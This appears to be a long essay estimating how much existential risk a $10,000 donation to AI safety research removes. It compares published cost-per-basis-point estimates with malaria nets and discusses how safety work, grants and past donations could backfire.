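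Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tasks with clear right answers make AI look more capable than it is in messy real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him about how capable AI is. In October, the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a horizon of a few hours instead of 27. But in March they had completed only 23% of tasks of that length, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

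If AI can now complete three-hour tasks and that length doubles every seven months, AI would reach year-long tasks in about five and a half years. The results of a gift made now could matter for three and a half years before that point. If the donor waited two years, the gift's results could matter for only one and a half.

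## Estimating how much risk a donation removes

The timing of a gift and the response of other donors matter only if the research lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the running example, $10,000 of extra research removes a one-in-100-million risk, but that figure is a placeholder. Several people have tried to estimate the real figure, usually as the cost of removing one basis point (0.01%) of existential risk.

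This unit is convenient for a $10,000 gift. If a basis point costs $1 billion, $10,000 pays for a hundred-thousandth of one, which is a risk of one in a billion. The same shortcut works at any price:

**risk removed by $10,000 = 1 ÷ (cost of one basis point, in dollars)**

The placeholder therefore corresponds to a price of $100 million per basis point. With 8 billion lives at stake and a 50% chance that the money changes what the organisation does, the expected number of lives saved is 4 billion divided by the price in dollars. That is 40 lives at $100 million and two lives at $2 billion. The nets also save two lives, so a donor who counts only people alive today would save more lives with the nets if a basis point costs more than $2 billion, and fewer if it costs less.

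### What $1 billion would do

Greaves and MacAskill start with the whole field and scale down. They acknowledge "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they rely on judgement. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%, and Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% over the coming century to be cautious. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of this risk. Multiplying the two figures, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, which works out to at most $10 billion per basis point.

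At that price, $10,000 removes a risk of 1 in 10 billion and saves 0.4 lives, a fifth of what the nets save. But Greaves and MacAskill intend this as a lower bound, because they want to show that even on cautious assumptions, AI safety beats nets for someone who counts future generations. If the experts' 1–10% replaces the 0.1%, the price falls to between $100 million and $1 billion, and the $10,000 saves between 4 and 40 lives.

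The 1% is harder to check than the 0.1%, because Greaves and MacAskill cite surveys about the size of the risk but give no source for how much of it $1 billion would remove. They were also writing in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. Funders now expect to spend nearly $2 billion in 2026. With diminishing returns, the next $10,000 will remove less risk than an average $10,000 from that first billion.

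Greaves and MacAskill also consider a much more pessimistic person, who puts the risk at 0.001% and thinks $1 billion would avert only 0.001% of that. Reducing the risk by one basis point would then cost $1 quadrillion. They consider these figures unreasonable when combined with a low estimate of the future population, but accept that this is contentious.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for asteroids is based on more measurements than their estimate for AI. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction if it hit, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. On their figures, each $10,000 spent on the survey reduced the risk of extinction by about 1 in 20 trillion.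 Their cautious estimate for AI is that the same amount removes 2,000 times as much risk, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that research has prevented.

### The field's total effect divided by its cost

NunoSempere instead asks how much risk the AI safety community has already removed, and divides what it cost by the answer. His inputs are ranges:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the community | 0.01% | 2% |
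| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years |

A basis point would cost about $315,000 if every input took its most favourable value, and $10.5 billion if every input took its least favourable. NunoSempere's range is narrower, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, because he treats the inputs as probability distributions, and they are unlikely to all be extreme at once.

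Most of the uncertainty comes from the amount of risk removed, where the high value is 200 times the low one. NunoSempere chose this range by intuition. He thought the community's effect was more than negligible but definitely below 5%, and took 2% as a reasonable maximum. He prefers to estimate the whole community's effect because one researcher's is too small for him to have an intuition about. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the community had removed more risk than he estimated, with fewer people and shorter careers, which would lower the cost of removing a basis point of risk. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

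A commenter on Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) pointed out that dividing the total effect by the total cost gives an average, but a donor pays for the next researcher, who will probably add less than the average. NunoSempere partly answers this by saying that a good training programme can select unusually able people. He thinks one such programme, MATS, is probably at least as cost-effective as the community's average.

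His results also depend on which average is used. The median price in his model is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because in some of the model's cases the community achieved almost nothing and each basis point was extremely expensive. To calculate expected impact, a donor should average the risk removed per dollar instead of the price per basis point. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $10 million or $1 billion. The mean price is $505 million. But spending $10 million removes either a whole basis point or a hundredth of one, for an average of 0.505, which works out to about $20 million per basis point. Calculated this way, NunoSempere's figure is about $7 million, although it depends heavily on his most optimistic cases.

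### How much each doubling of research helps

A third approach assumes that every doubling of total research effort cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Hazem (2026), then a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, used it in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* to build a calculator for comparing a career in AI safety with earning money to give away. The calculator assumes a 5% cut per doubling. The idea came from a comment on Taylor's post that suggested 5–10%, and Hazem says the number has no empirical basis.

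For a small addition to the total effort, the model gives:

**risk removed ≈ baseline risk × cut per doubling × (extra effort ÷ total effort) × 1.44**

The factor of 1.44 appears because adding 1% to the total effort takes it about 1.44% of the way to the next doubling. If a year of research costs $150,000, a $10,000 donation buys a fifteenth of a year. Hazem puts the field's total at roughly 15,000 researcher-years, so the donation adds 1 part in 225,000. If each doubling cuts the risk by 5%, the donation removes about 1 part in 3 million of the baseline risk.

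At Hazem's default baseline risk of 0.75%, the gift has an effect of 1 in 420 million and saves about ten lives. If the money paid for a recent graduate, it would save about three, because Hazem assumes that people in their first two years produce 30% as much as an average researcher. That figure is based on a study of Norwegian academics.

The 0.75% figure was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but one of its members pointed out that the group had published 25%. Even its most optimistic member had given a figure above 0.75%. Changing only that input raises the gift's estimated effect to 1 in 12 million and the estimated number of lives saved from about ten to 320.

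The wrong figure had been online for nearly six weeks. Several commenters had discussed the method without noticing the error, perhaps because 0.75% looked reasonable between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and hadn't checked this one. He also misdated a January 2023 forecast as January 2026. He added a correction above the article but left the text unchanged, warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

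Even without such errors, it is easy to apply the doubling model over too wide a range. Counting from a single researcher-year, 15,000 researcher-years is almost 14 doublings. If each doubling cut the risk by 5%, that work would already have roughly halved it, which is a much stronger claim than the 5% figure suggests.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a set of simple models from 2023, gets a larger effect from a similar assumption. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In one model, an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with each doubling of the workforce contributing equally. Under this assumption, an extra career would have averted 49 microdooms when the field had about 350 people, and would avert 16 with the 1,100 people Hazem counts in 2025. If a career lasts ten years at $150,000 a year, this growth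 has roughly tripled the cost of lowering the risk by one basis point (100 microdooms), from $3 million to $9.5 million.

Another of these models assumes that 10% of researchers account for 90% of the impact. Researchers then avert an average of 286 microdooms each, but the median researcher averts 31. A donor who funds a typical researcher would therefore avert about a ninth of the average.

### Models of single programmes

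An organisation can model one programme step by step instead of estimating the whole field's effect. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit separate from the Center for AI Policy, published models of programmes that draw people into the field. It measured their benefits in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year of work done now, at peak productivity, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The topic must be as relevant to safety as making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A year of less relevant or less skilled work counts as a fraction of a quality-adjusted year.

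The results varied enormously. The Atlas Fellowship, which served young students, cost $9 million and produced an estimated 43 research years, or 4.7 per $1 million. A student group produced 140 research years per $1 million. A social event at a machine-learning conference cost $5,200 and supposedly produced 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million.

The Center for AI Safety chose not to convert these results into basis points because that would require strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. Data on how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study is easier to find. But a donor comparing research with nets has to make the conversion. With the placeholder, a year of research removes a risk of 15 in 100 million, so $10,000 spent at the Atlas Fellowship's rate removes a risk of 1 in 140 million. At the social event's rate, it removes a risk of 1 in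 23,000 and saves more than 170,000 lives.

That figure isn't credible, because the organisers of a $5,200 party can't turn another $10,000 into 290 years of research. The estimate of 150 years for the original party is also hard to believe. The Center for AI Safety itself warned that programmes might compare differently at other budgets and that readers shouldn't take the numbers out of context.

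Its rankings also depended on how the value of research changes over time. The models treat research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that people who join a new subfield early do more to shape it. One year of research now is therefore worth six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because better AI systems would be available to study, one year now would be worth only 0.23 years then. Switching between these assumptions changes the relative value of present and future research by a factor of 26, and can reverse the order of programmes for students and for professionals.

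SoGive's *Thresholds 1* concludes that outside evaluators have no clearly reliable way to estimate how much existential risk a single project removes, and suggests assessing whole categories of projects instead. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, took a similar approach with a model that compares entire funds. One of the model's inputs, a 40% discount for how AI might disrupt other causes, came from informally asking several people. Analyses of individual AI safety projects are still rare. When Trazzi asked about an AI safety GiveWell in April 2026, Austin mentioned an analysis of AI safety YouTubers that he had written with Marcus Abramovitch, and said Manifund was not preparing any others.

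### Asking informed people

Because models depend this much on guesses, an alternative is to ask people for the final number directly. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) asked readers of a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Linch, who posted the question, was comfortable paying $100 million to remove a basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk, and would lean towards paying $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against paying but thought the project would deserve more research. At prices between $100 million and $1 billion, $10,000 would reduce the risk by between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

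Linch worked backwards from a project that people once declined to fund but later came to support, though Linch wouldn't say which. Linch then raised the price twice, first because people might be too optimistic about how much risk the project would remove, and then because more money might become available. The result is what Linch thought funders should be willing to pay for the next basis point, not a measurement of what past spending had achieved.

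Other answers ranged widely. Zach Stein-Perlman would have been "quite sad" to pay $100 million to reduce risk by one basis point, while another reader's gut estimate was $1 billion. William Kiely got a range of $34 million to $340 million by a method he called wrong. He assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports AI safety, do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health, and calculated the price this implied. A donor can't use his answer to compare AI safety with bed nets, because it already assumes that AI safety grants do more good.

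In September 2022 Linch added a warning that the numbers were off-the-cuff, and worried that people would build on them and then mistake the repetition for agreement. SoGive quoted this warning but still used the median of such answers, about $1 billion, as a tentative standard for charities. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction* uses the median of a similar collection, which works out to about $460 million per basis point. These figures may be reasonable, but they partly reuse the same opinions.

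### Why the estimates differ

The table shows each result as the effect of a $10,000 gift. The last column accounts for the 50% chance that the money changes what the organisation does.

| Method | Cost of a basis point | Risk removed by $10,000 | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of $1 billion | $10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.4 |
| Field's total effect divided by its cost | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 1 in 1.8 million to 1 in 1.25 billion | 2,200 to 3 |
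| Doubling model, 0.75% baseline risk | $420 million | 1 in 420 million | 10 |
| Doubling model, 25% baseline risk | $12 million | 1 in 12 million | 320 |
| Single programmes, using the placeholder | $23,000 to $140 million | 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 140 million | 170,000 to 28 |
| Linch's answer to the poll | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 40 to 4 |

Much of the disagreement is about baseline risk. The next table shows this by splitting each price into the baseline risk and the share of that risk that $1 billion would remove at the current rate. For NunoSempere's method, it uses his median price and a baseline of 15%, roughly the middle of the 7–30% he uses elsewhere.

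| Method | Baseline risk | Share removed by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Doubling model, as published | 0.75% | 3.2% |
| Field's total effect divided by its cost | 15% | 2.5% |
| Doubling model, corrected | 25% | 3.2% |

Removing a basis point of risk costs 800 times less in the corrected doubling model than in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. The model's higher baseline risk accounts for a factor of 250, and the larger share of that risk removed accounts for a factor of only 3.2. Linch's prices imply a much smaller share. If the total existential risk is one in six, the figure from Toby Ord that Linch's question refers to, then $1 billion removes between 0.06% and 0.6% of it.

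The agreement on a share of 1–3% is weak evidence that the figure is right, since none of these people measured it. People who have to choose a number may pick a few per cent because it sounds modest. Some people also put the baseline risk very high because they doubt that research can reduce it, so the two columns are not independent.

If the baseline risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the share is 2%, the price is $100 million. The running example's figures of one in 100 million and 40 lives can therefore stay. But estimates of 0.4 lives and 320 lives are also defensible, and most of these methods leave out the chance that the work backfires. Including it would raise the price.

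### What safety is worth and what to pay for it

Some published prices for a basis point are far higher than any of these because they estimate how much the reduction in risk is worth, not how much it costs to achieve. NunoSempere explains the difference with headphones. He estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, but he could buy an excellent pair for less than $500. The first estimate was enough reason to buy headphones, but he still needed to compare prices to decide which pair.

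A basis point of extinction risk is worth 800,000 lives in expectation if only people alive today count. At the nets' price of $5,000 a life, that comes to $4 billion, or $2 billion if the money has only a 50% chance of changing anything. This figure is useful for choosing between AI safety and nets, but a donor choosing between AI safety projects needs to know which one removes a basis point for the least money. NunoSempere suspects that people have confused what a basis point is worth with what it costs to remove, and that this has led them to overvalue speculative projects. The answers SoGive collected also mix the two, since they include some of NunoSempere's own estimates of what a basis point is worth, the lowest of which was $99 billion.

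In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) calculates that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. At that rate, removing one basis point (0.01%) of risk would be worth $300 billion to a country of 300 million people. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified without counting future generations. But this depends on how effective the spending is, so a donor can't use his result to work out what $10,000 achieves.

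Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of risk removed. At that price, saving the life of someone alive today costs $25,000, five times as much as with nets, so it is a better use of money than nets only for a donor who also counts future people. A commenter on Linch's question explained that the figure came from a project to speed up the response to new diseases, which Open Philanthropy chose because it seemed dependable and could absorb a lot of money. Open Philanthropy expected work on AI to be cheaper.

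To help funders decide what to pay, NunoSempere proposes two thresholds. The lower one assumes that people trying to reduce existential risk would gladly spend all their money to eliminate it. He supposes that they have $3–15 billion and that the risk is 7–30%. Spending $7 billion to remove a 15% risk, for example, works out to $4.7 million per basis point, and the mean of his full calculation is $5.4 million. By this threshold, funders should be eager to support any project that removes a basis point for less.

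NunoSempere bases the upper threshold on the largest effort he imagines humanity could plausibly make against a threat like misaligned AI. It would employ 10–100 million people for 5–50 years, at $20,000–200,000 a year each, and would reduce the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of these ranges gives a total of about $32 trillion, or roughly $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. He would reject anything more expensive as grossly inefficient or a case of Pascal's mugging, though he gives a range of $400 million to $23 billion per basis point for this threshold.

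Greaves and MacAskill's $10 billion figure is meant to support giving to AI safety, but it is above this $3 billion threshold. One reason is that they chose it as a lower bound on what money can do, while a funder would apply the threshold to a best estimate. Another is that the threshold is based on a 100% risk. If the risk from AI is only 0.1%, removing all ten basis points at $10 billion each would cost $100 billion. That would be a bargain for humanity, yet it would fail the threshold. The $2 billion break-even price with nets is a fairer test for the donor in the running example, although Greaves and MacAskill's figure is above that too.

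The thresholds also don't settle most decisions. The upper one, $3 billion, is more than 500 times the lower one, $5.4 million, and all of Linch's range and both versions of Hazem's calculation fall between them. The lower threshold, which NunoSempere worked out several years before publishing it in 2026, also rises with the money available. It would more than double if a tenth of the Anthropic founders' $112 billion pledge went to reducing existential risk.

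His review shows how easily these prices can go wrong. It cites a Rethink Priorities illustration in which $8–20 billion removes 0.6% of existential risk, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price should be $133–333 million per basis point, unless one of the quoted inputs is wrong. That is at least 25 times the threshold for enthusiastic funding, which the printed figure would meet.

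### Why no experiment can settle the number

Researchers can run experiments on the early steps between a donation and a safer world. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on a research fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, or choosing some of the fellows at random. Few organisations working on existential risk have tried this. Most projects are too small to give a clear result, though a fellowship could pool applicants from several years.

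Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how many more people became researchers, not how much risk each of them removes. NunoSempere's inputs for the risk removed per researcher differ by a factor of 200.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives won't help much either. Suppose one person believes that AI safety spending cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and another believes it achieved nothing. The first person then expects humanity to survive with 91% probability, and the second with 90%. If humanity does survive, an observer who initially thought the two views equally likely should be only 50.3% confident in the first.

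## The chance of doing harm, and what past donations show

Most of these estimates count only the good that AI safety work might do. NunoSempere says his own estimate includes only the risk that the AI safety community may have removed, because he thinks technical research is relatively harmless, but he isn't sure the community's overall effect has been positive. If some safety work raises the risk, the running estimate of 40 lives is too high, and the true figure could be below zero.

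### How safety work could raise the risk

Safety research can make AI easier to sell. In the late 2010s, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. The researchers wanted AI to do what people intend, but the method also helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT, whose success attracted money for more powerful systems.

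Defenders reply that companies would soon have invented something similar, and that a system that follows instructions is safer than one that doesn't. These arguments are partly convincing, but even slightly speeding up AI development can do serious harm. Suppose progress on safety depends on how much time researchers have before dangerous AI arrives. If the field has the 1,100 people Hazem counts, bringing that arrival forward by one day loses 1,100 days of work, or three years of one person's time. A researcher would cancel out a year of their own work by bringing it forward by eight hours.

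Warnings about powerful AI can also attract people who want to build it. NunoSempere points out that the AI safety community was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted imitators he considers less principled, such as Mistral and Inflection AI. More general publicity seems unlikely to do much further damage, since AI's power is already widely known and investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Research that reveals a particular way to make AI more capable could still do harm.

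Weak research can do harm by taking up the time of people who could be doing something better. Some critics say useless work always does harm, because it always distracts someone. The usual reply is that young fields produce a lot of poor work and people learn from it. But grantmakers have so little time that a poor project can easily displace a good one. The harm from such a distraction is usually no greater than the value the displaced work would have had.

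False reassurance from a safety test can lead a company to release more dangerous systems. Suppose a company without a test would release half of all dangerous systems and hold back the rest out of general caution. If it adopts a test and releases everything that passes, it will release fewer dangerous systems if the test misses 40% of them, but more if the test misses 60%, even though the test still catches many. Defenders of testing can fairly reply that some companies would otherwise release almost everything, in which case even a poor test helps.

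A donor can respond by choosing work that seems unlikely to backfire. NunoSempere suggests interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, but notes that even this could signal to others that AI is powerful. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, tentatively ranks governance and evaluations as fairly safe, a pause in AI development as riskier because less scrupulous developers might get ahead, and designing new abilities for AI agents as riskier still. Her general rule is that a small change to a well-understood system is easier to predict than an upheaval, especially one that other people will react to.

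### Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a model that compares charities across causes and accounts for the chance that a project backfires. The model simulates a project 150,000 times. In each run, it draws at random whether the project affects the risk of catastrophe, whether that effect is good or bad, and whether a catastrophe follows.

One of its examples is a small project on AI misalignment. According to secondhand accounts of the default settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. Multiplying the remaining 3.6% by 70% and 30% gives about a 2.5% chance of lowering the risk and a 1.1% chance of raising it. These are the chances of changing the risk, not of preventing or causing a catastrophe. A commenter quotes the model's estimate that the project would reduce existential risk by between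 0.01 and 0.55 basis points, so even a success would rarely decide the outcome.

To apply this to the $10,000 gift, suppose the 40 lives are what it would save in expectation if every effect were good. Let *p* be the chance that an effect is good, and *m* the size of a bad effect relative to a good one. Then:

**lives saved = 40 × [*p* − (1 − *p*) × *m*]**

| Chance that an effect is good | Harm 0.3 times the benefit | Harm equal to the benefit | Harm twice the benefit |
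|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 32 | 28 |
| 70% | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| 55% | 17 | 4 | −14 |
| 50% | 14 | 0 | −20 |

If *p* is the chance that the gift helps rather than harms, and *m* is the size of the harm relative to the benefit, the gift does more harm than good on average when *p* is below *m* ÷ (1 + *m*). That threshold is 50% if harms and benefits are equally large, and 67% if harms are twice as large. In the second case, a donor who is 70% confident that a project will help still has little reason to fund it.

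Secondhand accounts disagree about the model's default for *m*. One describes it as a 30% rise in the probability of extinction, and another as a rise equal to 30% of the reduction that success would bring. The second is far more plausible, because a small project that could lower the risk by at most about half a basis point would hardly raise it by thousands of basis points. With that reading, the estimate is 24 lives saved, but a harm of 0.3 times the benefit seems optimistic when one of the dangers is helping to start a new AI company. Setting *m* at 1, which makes the harm as large as the benefit, gives a more cautious estimate of 16 lives to use from here, still eight times what the nets save.

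The chance of harm matters more when the benefit is small. If a basis point costs $1 billion instead of $100 million, the gift saves at most four lives. Assuming harmful effects would be as large as good ones, the gift is then better than the nets only if the chance that any effect it has is good exceeds 75%. At $100 million, that chance need only exceed 52.5%. Clatterbuck similarly argues that large projects can be worthwhile despite a fair chance of backfiring if they remove a great deal of risk, but that failure and backfire become extremely important at the 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion that researchers usually consider realistic.

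Laura Duffy (2023), then at Rethink Priorities, tested this with 12 scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk of any kind. Four of them form two pairs that differ only in the chance that an effect is good:

| Risk removed per $1 billion if the effect is good | Chance that an effect is good | Expected reduction per $1 billion | Lives saved by the $10,000 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
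| 0.5 to 5 basis points | 90% | 1.6 basis points | 6 |
| 0.5 to 5 basis points | 55% | 0.8 basis points | 3 |
| 5 to 15 basis points | 90% | 7.2 basis points | 29 |
| 5 to 15 basis points | 55% | 3.5 basis points | 14 |

The last column keeps the 50% chance that the money changes what the organisation does. Lowering the chance of a good effect from 90% to 55% halves the benefit in both pairs, but the result stays positive. Duffy assumes that a bad effect is only 0.1 to 0.6 times the size of a good one. If they were the same size, the same change would cut the benefit by seven-eighths.

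### What the model can't settle

The corrected cost of $133 million to $333 million per basis point is uncertain. It holds if the 0.6% reduction in risk that NunoSempere converted wrongly already allows for the chance of failure. The 0.6% comes from this model's largest AI project, which a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement says has a 3% chance of success. If the 0.6% does allow for failure, a success would have to remove about 20 percentage points of risk, but another commenter quotes the model's estimate that a successful project would remove between 0.1 and 5.

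The 0.6% may instead be the reduction if the project succeeds. According to secondhand accounts, the project has a 97.3% chance of no effect, with the same 70% and 30% split between benefit and harm otherwise, and harms 0.3 times as large as benefits. With those figures, the expected reduction is only about one basis point, at a price of $8 billion to $20 billion. The $10,000 gift would save 12 to 30 lives at the lower prices and 0.2 to 0.5 at these higher ones, so the choice between AI safety and nets depends on which reading of the 0.6% is correct.

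Rethink Priorities tells users to put "very little trust" in the defaults, which its staff couldn't agree on. The defaults for large AI projects were pessimistic because alignment might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or so easy that the money isn't needed. One reader objected that spending billions should be more likely than spending a little both to help and to do harm, and a member of the team agreed.

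Running more simulations doesn't easily settle whether the expected effect is positive or negative either. With a long future at stake, the model's average swings between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next. If a project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and survival, it matters in only one or two of those runs, and a single backfire can outweigh everything else. The average stabilizes after billions of runs, but this only makes the arithmetic more precise and provides no evidence that 70% is the right input.

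Rethink Priorities also warns that the model treats its inputs as independent. Suppose the gift has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of backfiring, and changes the risk by the same amount either way, but the future is worth three times as much in the cases where it backfires. The benefits then have a weight of 0.7 (0.7 × 1) and the harms 0.9 (0.3 × 3), so the gift is harmful in expectation even though it usually helps.

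Some donors also give extra weight to harm they cause themselves. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes a choice between a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and a riskier option with a 3% chance of saving 1,200 and a 1% chance of killing 1,800. The riskier option saves more people in expectation (18 rather than 12), but many people would hesitate to choose it. In Rethink Priorities' calculations, even slight aversion to doing harm or achieving nothing made the more speculative existential-risk projects rank below doing nothing. That ranking reflects the preferences of such a donor and doesn't mean that the projects would make the world worse on average.

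### Katharine McCormick and the contraceptive pill

Past donations offer a different kind of evidence, because their consequences are at least partly known. Philanthropists often cite Katharine McCormick, an American heiress with a degree in biology. In 1953 she began paying for Gregory Pincus's research on a contraceptive pill. She gave roughly $2 million, most of the project's funding, and American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

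Pincus had few other sources of funding. The US government did not support this kind of research, Planned Parenthood had given him only small grants, and drug companies were afraid of boycotts. But chemists at two companies, Syntex and Searle, had already made suitable hormones, and Searle supplied the one Pincus used in the approved pill. Someone would probably have developed a pill eventually, so McCormick's money is best credited with making it available sooner. If the pill arrived five years sooner because of her money, she paid $400,000 for each year gained.

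People who value access to contraception generally consider this donation one of the best ever made, while the Catholic Church opposes what it achieved. Supporters also have to count the harms against it. Pincus and his colleagues tested the pill on women in Puerto Rico without properly explaining the risks, and the first versions contained much more hormone than later ones and gave some users blood clots.

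McCormick's example is weaker evidence about a gift of $10,000, which would have been half a per cent of what she gave. She was willing to pay for whatever the research needed, so a smaller donor would mostly have saved her money.

### The Singularity Institute and DeepMind

Early donors to the Singularity Institute helped pay for an annual conference as well as research. According to the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, the 2010 conference brought more than 600 people to San Francisco. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, reportedly used it to meet Peter Thiel, an investor and major donor to the institute. Thiel's fund then invested about £1.4 million in the company, a large part of its first funding.

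The gifts people announced beneath the matching appeal that winter, including one of $13,200, came months too late to pay for that meeting. An earlier gift of $10,000 could have been decisive for DeepMind only if the conference would not have happened without it, the founders would not have reached Thiel some other way, and no other investor would have replaced him. Multiplying invented chances of 1 in 50, 1 in 2 and 1 in 4 for these conditions gives a 1 in 400 chance that all three held.

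The last of those chances is the hardest to judge. Hassabis recalled that few investors at the time would consider a company that aimed to build general AI, so he sought out Thiel. But Hassabis was already a successful game designer and neuroscientist, and DeepMind soon found other backers, including Jaan Tallinn. Without the meeting, the company might have started a year later or on a smaller scale, and no one can say how much that would have changed AI.

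People who worry about AI disagree about whether this was good. DeepMind's founders took the dangers seriously and hired safety researchers, and a company that cared less might otherwise have led the field. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and fear of Google's lead was one reason others founded OpenAI. A gift meant to make AI safer may have helped start an AI race. If so, one introduction at a conference may have affected the risk more than all the research the institute paid for that year. That is a reason to doubt that harms are only 0.3 times as large as benefits.

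### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The grant made up nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million OpenAI received in total donations, although its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. However, OpenAI already had wealthy supporters before the grant, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

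When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it said it expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI, not from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and could influence decisions about safety. Estimating the grant's impact therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if someone else had held that seat. Karnofsky's own view is useful but not independent, because he had close personal ties to OpenAI's staff, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in the announcement.

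Defenders of the grant can point to the safety research OpenAI did in those years. Critics say the grant lent a safety funder's reputation to a company that went on to speed up the AI race. Both sides can cite some of the same events. Several OpenAI employees left in 2020 and founded Anthropic, which some people consider a more careful developer and others consider one more competitor. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which then included a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. This might show that board seats gave safety advocates real power, or that they lost that power when they used it.

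The grant is a clear example of a gift whose size is known but which may have done either good or harm. If the seat had a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be a tenth of what it would be if the seat were certain to lower the risk. The public record isn't precise enough to show whether the chance of lowering the risk was 55% or 45%.

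### What hindsight and selection do to the evidence

People remember these gifts because something important followed. Suppose donors make 5,000 gifts, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding whether some project succeeds, and five turn out to be decisive. If historians write about four of those five and 25 of the other 4,995, someone who reads all 29 accounts will find that about one gift in seven was decisive, when the true rate is one in a thousand.

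Selection also distorts the record of whether donations helped or harmed, but the bias could run in either direction. Charities like to tell stories about gifts that led to great advances, while critics prefer stories about gifts that led to disasters. Neither group has much reason to write about a safety paper that nobody read, or one that distracted three researchers for a month. The stories may also exaggerate how much depended on one donor. A founder who was close to running out of money remembers the investor who agreed, but never learns whether another investor would have agreed the following week.

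Once we know how things turned out, it is hard to judge what a donor could reasonably have expected. In 2010 DeepMind was one of many new companies with an ambitious plan and no product. A donor who foresaw a small chance that the conference would help create a leading AI company, and thought this would probably be good, did not necessarily reason badly, even if the result was harmful. Likewise, a donation can be careless even if it happens to pay for a breakthrough.

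A fairer test would take every gift from one funder over several years, including the failures, and compare the results with predictions the funder wrote down in advance. The comments beneath the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* are a small, accidental sample of this kind, although the donors made no numerical predictions. One person gave $2,700, which was the whole balance of a bank account. Another gave $640, and a student gave $100. Nobody can trace any of those gifts to a particular result.

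Such a test could show how often gifts start organisations, pay for research that others use, or visibly backfire, but it could not check the chance that a gift prevents a catastrophe. If each $10,000 gift had a 1-in-200-million chance of preventing one, there would be a 99.995% chance that none of 10,000 such gifts did.

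## Estimating what is at stake

After the allowance for harm, the $10,000 gift lowers the chance of catastrophe by two in a billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today are at stake, it saves 16 lives in expectation, compared with two for the nets. The gift would still match the nets if it lowered the risk, on balance, by one in four billion. At the older cost of $4,000 a life that Greaves and MacAskill use, the nets would save 2.5 lives, and the gift would have to lower the risk by about one in three billion to match them.

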